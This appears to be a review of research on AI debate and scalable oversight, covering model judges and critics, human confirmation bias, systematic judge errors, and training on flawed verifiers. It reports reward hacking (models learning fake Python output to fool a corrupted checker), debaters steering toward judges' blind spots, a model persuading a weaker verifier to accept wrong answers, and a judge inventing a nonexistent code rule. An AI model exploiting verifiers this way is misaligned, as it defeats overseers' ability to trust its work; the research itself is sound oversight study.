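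Debate doesn't always help when a model is better at checking answers than at finding them. The debaters solved 60% to 74% of the problems and judged 76% to 91% of the answers correctly, but this gap was also large in the two pairs that didn't benefit. A critic that accepted every answer would be right as often as the proposer, so the gap is weak evidence of how well a critic finds errors.

The researchers had Claude Opus review transcripts of the judges' verdicts to test whether the judges had checked the claims. A judge got credit for doing its own work, such as tracing the program or building a counterexample. The table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did such work.

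| Judge | Consultancy | Full debate | Answer and one critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% | 25% |

The two judges that didn't benefit did less of their own checking once a critic was present. In one case, the gpt-oss proposer's program printed 4 instead of 1 for an input of 0. The critic pointed out that the program failed on this input. The judge replied with a table stating that the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1. No such rule existed, and the judge accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

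A single AI reviewer produced these rates, no human checked them, and one of the judges it rated was, like the reviewer, a Claude Opus model. A drop from 82% to 16% is probably too large to be an artefact of the reviewer, but small differences between judges mean little.

In the successful pairs, a judge that saw the critic's statement scored within three points of the critic's macro-F1. A developer could therefore have used the critic's verdicts directly and got about the same accuracy. The judge is useful when the developer doesn't trust the critic. However, these critics had no incentive to mislead, so the experiment doesn't test how well a judge would resist a critic that did.

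### One critique does most of the work

The rebuttals made almost no difference. In the three successful pairs, full debate and a single critique led to the same verdict on 94% to 99% of the problems, with no detectable difference in macro-F1. A single critique is also cheaper, at about 2 cents per problem in the larger Qwen pair, compared with 6 cents for a full debate.

Adding arguments for the proposer's side did not substitute for a critic. The researchers tried two independent consultants, each defending its own answer to the same programming problem. This had no clear effect on the larger Qwen pair and lowered the smaller pair's macro-F1 by 5.6 points.

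These results concern verdicts on finished answers. If developers trained the debaters on the verdicts, the later rounds might still be useful, for example by giving the debaters practice at finding flaws in each other's arguments.

### How the errors arise

According to the transcript reviews, judges usually accept wrong answers because they check too little. On the puzzles, in 89% to 100% of false acceptances, the judge adopted the proposer's rule and then checked whether the answer followed it, which a wrong answer can do if the rule is wrong too. On code, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B mostly restated the proposer's claims and treated that as a check.

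A good critique gives the judge something else to test. One programming problem asks for a tree, a branching structure of connected points, in which a certain total equals a given number. For three points the total must be at least 5, but the proposer's program also accepted smaller numbers. Without the critic, the judge traced the problem's examples and one other easy case, then accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the lower limit, the judge calculated it independently, tried an impossible number that neither debater had tested, and rejected the program.

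False rejections tend to come from bad reasoning rather than a lack of reasoning. In 67% to 100% of them, the judge argued for the wrong verdict. In one debate, both models correctly agreed that a program worked, but the judge claimed that it would overwrite the last item in a list. The line just before the one the judge quoted prevents this.

When critics miss an error, it is usually because they accepted the proposer's view of the problem, which may be more likely when the critic and proposer are copies of the same model. Critics also invent bugs, as the code reviewers described earlier did. Critics objected to right answers in 3% to 11% of all cases on code but in less than 2% on the puzzles. The researchers suggest that a false account of what a program does can sound plausible to a judge that doesn't run the program, whereas a false puzzle rule has to fit several worked examples.

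They recommend rewarding critics for objections that a judge can test, such as a specific input that makes the program fail, and letting critics agree when they find nothing wrong.

### Five pairs and a stronger judge

Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Both conditions held in all three successful pairs and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either condition is enough on its own. The successful pairs also contained the most capable models, so general capability might explain the difference. The researchers suggest that developers test a critic and judge on a small labelled sample before relying on debate.

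The size of the gain also depends on the judge. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters, macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.81 after consultancy but only from 0.83 to 0.84 after debate, so the benefit of debate shrank from 14 points to about 3. When they also simplified the prompt, the remaining gain was no longer statistically significant.

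A simpler prompt also helped the smaller judge, but only in consultancy. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example itself. Removing these and other instructions raised the consultancy score to 0.77. Part of the original 14-point gain therefore came from a prompt that made the judge worse at consultancy. The same change lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores in every set-up, partly because the model produced more verdicts the program couldn't read.

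The two conditions may become harder to satisfy together as models improve. A critic can help most when the judge is much worse at the task, but such a judge may also be unable to check the critic's claims. With programs and grid puzzles, a judge can test a specific input or compare two grids even if it could not have solved the problem, but it may have no similar way to check an objection to a research plan.

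### Confirmation bias in human evaluators

People also find it hard to judge an answer independently once they have seen it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers, and the model answered 75% of the questions correctly.

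In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, before and after talking to a GPT-3.5 model. Half of them first read model-written arguments for both answers. The conversations raised accuracy overall, but only to 71%, less than they would have scored by always accepting the model's original answer. The reported figures imply that they accepted about 62% of the model's wrong answers and rejected about 18% of its right ones.

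Reading both arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall. It did help on the questions the model had got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern with model judges, which were better at catching a model's wrong choices when that model had an opponent.

The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and explanation first. Half also received GPT-4's list of points to investigate. The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it scored 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the points were likely to lead a non-expert's research in a useful direction.

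After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A long explanation contains many true statements, and confirming some of them can make a wrong conclusion seem more credible. A $15 bonus for each correct answer, offered to some participants, did not prevent the effect.

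The experiment can't fully separate this bias from the difficulty of the questions, since research could also mislead someone who had never seen the model's answer. A separate group of ten people without AI help also scored 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, but the group is too small to show that seeing the answers lowered people's scores.

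Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Some of the success may therefore have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. This strategy combines two sources of knowledge without detecting the model's errors, and it becomes less useful as the model's knowledge comes to include what people know.

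The researchers got these disappointing results with simple methods and did not test a full debate. Debate has helped people with strong prior beliefs in at least one experiment. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) found that debate beat consultancy by 4% to 10% on claims about COVID-19 and climate change. On the COVID-19 claims, debate improved accuracy by up to 15.2% for people with mainstream beliefs and by 4.7% for sceptics.

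Presentation can still sway people who judge a debate. In an experiment with 369 participants, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that argument style shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points on average.

### When a judge confers with a critic

Some automated evaluation systems use "debate" for a different procedure, in which a judge and a critic discuss the judge's verdict. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such discussions reduce a judge's biases. The judge scored two answers to the same prompt. The critic, whose prompt encouraged it to disagree, commented on the scores and gave its own. The judge could then revise its verdict, and the exchange continued for three rounds.

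The researchers measured bias by making one change to the input and counting how often the verdict stayed the same. They swapped the two answers, lengthened one of them, added a statement that most people preferred one, or had the models reason about the task first. They used four models from 2024 and early 2025 in nine combinations of judge and critic.

The verdicts became less consistent after the first round in every combination, for all four changes. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave the same verdict in both orders on 82% of one set of pairs when judging alone, and on 72% after one round with another copy of itself as critic. Further rounds did not restore consistency or reduce it much more.

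Some of this loss may be noise. A critic assigned to disagree can change a close verdict even when the input stays the same, and a consistency score counts that change as bias. When the models reason first, a changed verdict may also be an improvement. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiment could agree, which may be a better design for judges that are easily swayed.

Ma and colleagues had better results with a meta-judge, a model that reads several independent verdicts and either picks one or writes its own. Its consistency was usually within about 2% of a single judge's, and it often became less sensitive to answer order when it had more verdicts to read. When GPT-4o-mini wrote its own verdict after reading four others, its consistency between answer orders on one dataset rose from 79% to 85%.

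A critic without the bias also helped. The researchers used a method called PINE, which changes how a model processes its input so that the order of the answers can't affect its verdict. On the other dataset, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in both orders on 79% of pairs when judging alone. After three rounds of debate, the figure was 65% with another copy of itself as critic and 83% with the PINE critic. Adding the PINE model's verdict to those a meta-judge read made little difference, and the meta-judge was no more likely to pick that verdict than the others.

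## What a consistent bias does to oversight schemes: the UK AI Security Institute's analysis

A judge's mistakes can be random or consistent, and taking a majority vote over repeated answers reduces only the random ones. Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict on 20% of questions. If its mistakes are independent, asking five times and taking the majority lowers the error rate to about 6%. If it is always wrong about the same 20% of questions, the error rate stays at 20% regardless of the number of votes. The high correlations between a model's repeated votes, described earlier, suggest that many of its errors are consistent.

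Consistent errors are especially dangerous in a debate, because a debater can look for them. Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented debate as an oversight method, now works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), he considers how a debate could still reach the right result when the judge makes such errors. AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* traces these errors in people to causes such as limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots.

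### Assuming that errors are rare

In theory, a debate stands in for a much longer process, in which someone settles a hard question by splitting it into smaller questions, splitting those again, and asking the judge every one of the smallest questions. This would take far too many judgments. In a debate, Alice defends a claim, Bob attacks it, and their dispute narrows to a few small questions that the judge can rule on. But the debate is only as reliable as the full process, which also depends on the judge.

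Irving assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, ε, and that nobody knows which ones. The debate then gets an extra rule:

1. Bob picks a set of questions that makes up at most ε of the total.
2. Whenever the debate puts one of those questions to the judge, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any other.

Bob can pick the questions that the judge gets wrong and correct the answers, so Alice can't win by relying on the judge's errors. But Bob can also replace right answers with wrong ones. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins only if some argument for the claim works no matter which fraction ε of the answers is wrong. She therefore loses when a claim is true but every argument for it is fragile. Irving is less sure what happens when the debaters' computing power is limited.

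Bob's set is too large to list, so Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob before the debate and asking the copy whether each question is in the set. Sampling ordinary questions would show whether the copy places too many in the set. But the frozen copy would have to plan for much of the debate in advance, which could be very hard.

### Steering the debate towards the judge's errors

Whether the assumption holds depends on which questions are counted. Suppose a judge is wrong on 1% of the questions that people normally ask. A debater trained to win may learn to steer debates towards that 1%. If half of the debates end on those questions, the judge will be wrong in half of all debates, even though its accuracy on normal questions is still 99%.

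Researchers can learn which questions the judge receives by running the trained debaters, but they may not know what a normal mix of questions would be. Whichever mix they use, they still have to assume that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions.

The forum post *Can we trust the judge?* proposes modelling human judges of debates with signal detection theory. A judge's sensitivity (d') and threshold on ordinary questions would not reveal flaws that the judge might miss in a debate, because the debaters choose which questions to ask. The post also discusses training one debater, Bob, against a fixed version of the other, Alice, to find such flaws, which would test the judge on more relevant questions.

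### Arguments that can absorb errors

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of a robust argument. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the sound papers in a field support it, and Alice says that two thirds of the papers are sound and support it. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers are sound and support it, so Alice is wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks a paper at random from Alice's two thirds, he has at least a one in four chance (1/6 divided by 2/3) of finding one she is wrong about. Ten random picks would find one about 94% of the time.

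Now suppose Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim. One bad paper would overturn the result, so Bob may have to check all 50. In the protocol that Li and colleagues propose, Bob can instead show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice then loses.

The saving grows when the debaters split claims repeatedly. Splitting a claim into 99 parts three times gives 970,299 pieces at the bottom. If every split is as robust as the two-thirds example, one pass through the debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false piece, and 300 passes would reach one about 99% of the time. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if its only information about the judge comes from asking questions.

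Their proof treats the judge's answers as correct by definition, so it doesn't cover a judge who is consistently wrong. The two-thirds argument can tolerate errors on up to a sixth of the papers. If the judge wrongly trusts a flawed statistical method that a fifth of the papers use, the argument can fail.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) suggests adding redundancy by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps when a mistake depends on the wording or the person, but not when everyone trusts the same flawed method.

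### Can anyone measure the error rate?

In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε, since many important questions have no known answers to compare with the judge's. Irving replied that there are roughly two options. Researchers could sometimes get more accurate answers by giving a team of experts more time, then compare the judge's answers with those, though they would also need to know the normal mix of questions. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the debates stop producing useful work, then lower it slightly. Irving admits that this second option "isn't amazing". It bases ε on how much caution is possible while the debates stay useful, which may be less than the judge's errors require.

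Wei Dai also doubted that many arguments could survive Bob's interventions. Suppose the judge could face a million equally likely questions and ε is 1%. Bob can then override 10,000 answers, more than enough to cover all 99 papers in the earlier example. Bob can target those papers because, in the version with a frozen copy, Bob sees the main question before choosing which answers to override. An argument is therefore safe only if it draws on a large share of the possible questions, or if the limit applies to a much narrower set of questions. Irving's reply did not address this objection.

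### When the judge is a model

Irving's analysis also applies to a model judge, because it assumes only that the judge answers questions and is sometimes wrong. Where labelled questions exist, a model's error rate is easier to measure than a human's, because researchers can run the model on many of them. But they can also train a debater against the model for millions of rounds, and every copy of the judge has the same weaknesses.

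Developers know of some of those weaknesses, such as position bias, and can largely correct for them. The assumption about ε is meant for errors that nobody has found.

Using more model judges may not improve accuracy. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people and models choose between two statements about a technology before and after a debate. People's accuracy rose from 41% to 58%, and reached 65% in a separate experiment with weighted group voting. Among models without an assigned prior belief, GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. No method of combining model judges significantly improved their accuracy. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started with far fewer errors to correct than people did, so the comparison is uneven.

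### Training on a biased verdict

Training can make a rare but consistent error common, even without an opponent looking for it. In a simplified example, a model's outputs start out 90% right, 9% visibly wrong and 1% wrong in a way that the verifier usually misses. The verifier accepts 95% of the right answers, 5% of the visible errors and 99% of the errors it usually misses. Each round of training scales the share of each kind of output in proportion to how often the verifier accepts it.

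| Rounds of training | Right | Visibly wrong | Missed errors | Accepted by the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 86.9% |
| 1 | 98.3% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 94.6% |
| 2 | 98.8% | under 0.1% | 1.2% | 95.0% |
| 50 | 92.0% | 0% | 8.0% | 95.3% |
| 100 | 59.3% | 0% | 40.7% | 96.6% |

Training helps at first because it removes the visible errors. After that, each round multiplies the ratio of missed errors to right answers by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. The acceptance rate keeps rising, so a developer who watches only that rate will think training is still helping.

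The growth also depends on how often the verifier rejects right answers. If it accepted 99% of them, the errors it misses would have no advantage over right answers and would level off at about 1.1%. If it accepted only 90%, those errors would reach 57% after 50 rounds.

At the start, the verifier accepts 14.4% of all wrong answers. A second verifier with the same overall rate, but an equal chance of accepting each wrong answer, would leave only about 0.04% of the output wrong after three rounds. An initial test of their error rates would not distinguish the two, even though the first verifier eventually lets errors fill the output.

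*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives the general rule for a verifier that makes random errors. Training improves a model if the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, and makes it worse if the reverse is true. In the example, the verifier initially accepts 95% of right answers and 14.4% of wrong ones, a difference of 80.6 points. But for the missed errors alone, the difference is −4 points, and this determines the effect of training once the visible errors are gone.

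Real training doesn't reweight fixed kinds of answers in this way. A model can learn to make errors that it didn't make at first, and a developer can stop training early or find a missed error by hand.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested how consistent errors affect real training. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using an exact checker that they had deliberately corrupted. Moderate random errors only slowed training. But when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy collapsed to near zero, because the models learned to write imitation Python code and invent its output. When the checker instead accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the models mostly added the word to valid reasoning, and their accuracy levelled off below the normal level.

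A checker's initial error rate did not predict how much it harmed the results. The researchers had one checker accept wrong answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low, and another accept wrong answers in only one of those directions. The second checker accepted fewer wrong answers at first but led to worse results, probably because it rewarded the models for always erring in the same direction.

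Consistent false rejections usually did less harm. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved. False rejections do matter in the example above, because they give an advantage to the errors the checker misses.

Using the exact checker once every ten steps also helped, and mostly prevented accuracy from levelling off. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. In most cases the model kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

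Language-model judges can cause the same kind of failure without deliberate corruption. *Checking the Checkers* describes a judge that tended to accept answers with stock openings. After training, 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:".

### Combining evidence that shares a flaw

Errors can also matter when each piece of work looks sound. In the AISI paper *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research needed to show that the next generation of AI is safe. They worry that this research could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it.

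Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors tend to be the ones they miss. The agents may also make mistakes that people don't expect or use arguments that people can't follow.

Combining the results creates another problem. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest that the next model isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work, they are much weaker evidence than ten independent papers.

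The difference can be large. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the chance of scheming is 50% before anyone reads the papers. Each paper has a 90% chance of being reassuring if the model isn't scheming and a 45% chance if it is. After ten independent reassuring papers, the chance of scheming is about 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false and that, if it is, each paper has a 90% chance of being reassuring whether or not the model is scheming. The chance of scheming after ten reassuring papers is then about 9%, or more than 90 times as high. A hundred more papers of the same kind would still leave it at about 9%, because none of them tests the assumption.

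Debate doesn't yet solve this problem. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a debate usually breaks a claim into steps that together prove it, whereas a safety assessment combines uncertain findings that may depend on one another. A judge could rule correctly on every paper and still reach the wrong conclusion by treating the papers' findings as independent. The researchers suggest having agents condense a large body of work into a few new studies that people can check more carefully.

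The institute's paper makes an argument about future systems and does not measure how often such safety assessments fail. Human researchers also make mistakes in common, and later experiments often expose them. But a wrong safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

### Limiting false acceptance against any strategy

A low average rate of false acceptance gives little protection against a model that can search for the false claims a verifier will accept. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* therefore requires a limit on false acceptance that holds for every strategy the model being checked might use. A verifier with known length or position biases would qualify only if someone could show that no way of answering exploits them often enough to exceed that limit.

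The paper's main example is a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, for example that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap, and picks one at random to check against the original records. If there are 100 requirements and at least one fails, each check has at least a 1% chance of finding a failure. Persuasive arguments from the model can't reduce that chance, because the model doesn't choose the requirement or control the records.

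If the organiser carries out each check correctly 90% of the time, limiting false acceptance to 5% takes more than 300 successful checks. One failed check is enough to reject the schedule, so if every mistake by the organiser caused a false alarm, a correct schedule would almost never pass. Even with 99.9% reliability, about a quarter of correct schedules would fail.

Some tasks can be checked much more efficiently. To test whether a matrix, a grid of numbers, is the product of two others, a reviewer can multiply each side of the equation by the same random list of numbers and compare the results. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, a wrong product passes this test at most half the time, so it passes five independent tests at most about 3% of the time.

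A language model that judges arguments offers no such guarantee. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to difficult science questions, and the verifier, Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted 6% of those answers. When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model, Haiku accepted 9%, but the difference could be due to chance. These rates apply to two sets of instructions, and a model trained to fool Haiku might succeed more often.

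Haiku's verdicts also became less useful on harder questions. When Sonnet wasn't told to defend wrong answers, Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's right first answers and 15% of its wrong ones without revision. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 25% of the right ones and 32% of the wrong ones. The reversal could be due to chance, but Haiku clearly wasn't favouring right answers.

### Replacing judgment with tests and proofs

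Some tasks don't need a model's judgment. A program can run tests on code, and a proof checker such as Lean can confirm that each step of a mathematical proof follows from the rules. Neither result depends on how long the work is, how confident it sounds or who wrote it.

Tests can still consistently miss errors. *Checking the Checkers* describes an attack on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. The attack found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. The effect on training depends on whether the model learns to exploit gaps in the tests. In another study, weak tests raised the measured reward by about eight points without reducing accuracy on new problems, and false acceptances didn't increase over 800 training steps.

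A proof checker such as Lean has a different limitation. It can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the intended question. One system had a model translate its answers into formal statements and then prove them. About 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong, presumably because of translation mistakes. Even so, training with rewards based on these proofs worked about as well as training with rewards based on an answer key.

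Many research tasks have no complete test or formal statement. Li and colleagues give the example of an AI agent doing a social science project. A program can rerun the agent's reported calculations, but this would not reveal whether the agent had tried hundreds of subgroups and reported only the most surprising result. A person or another model would still have to judge whether the analysis was sound.
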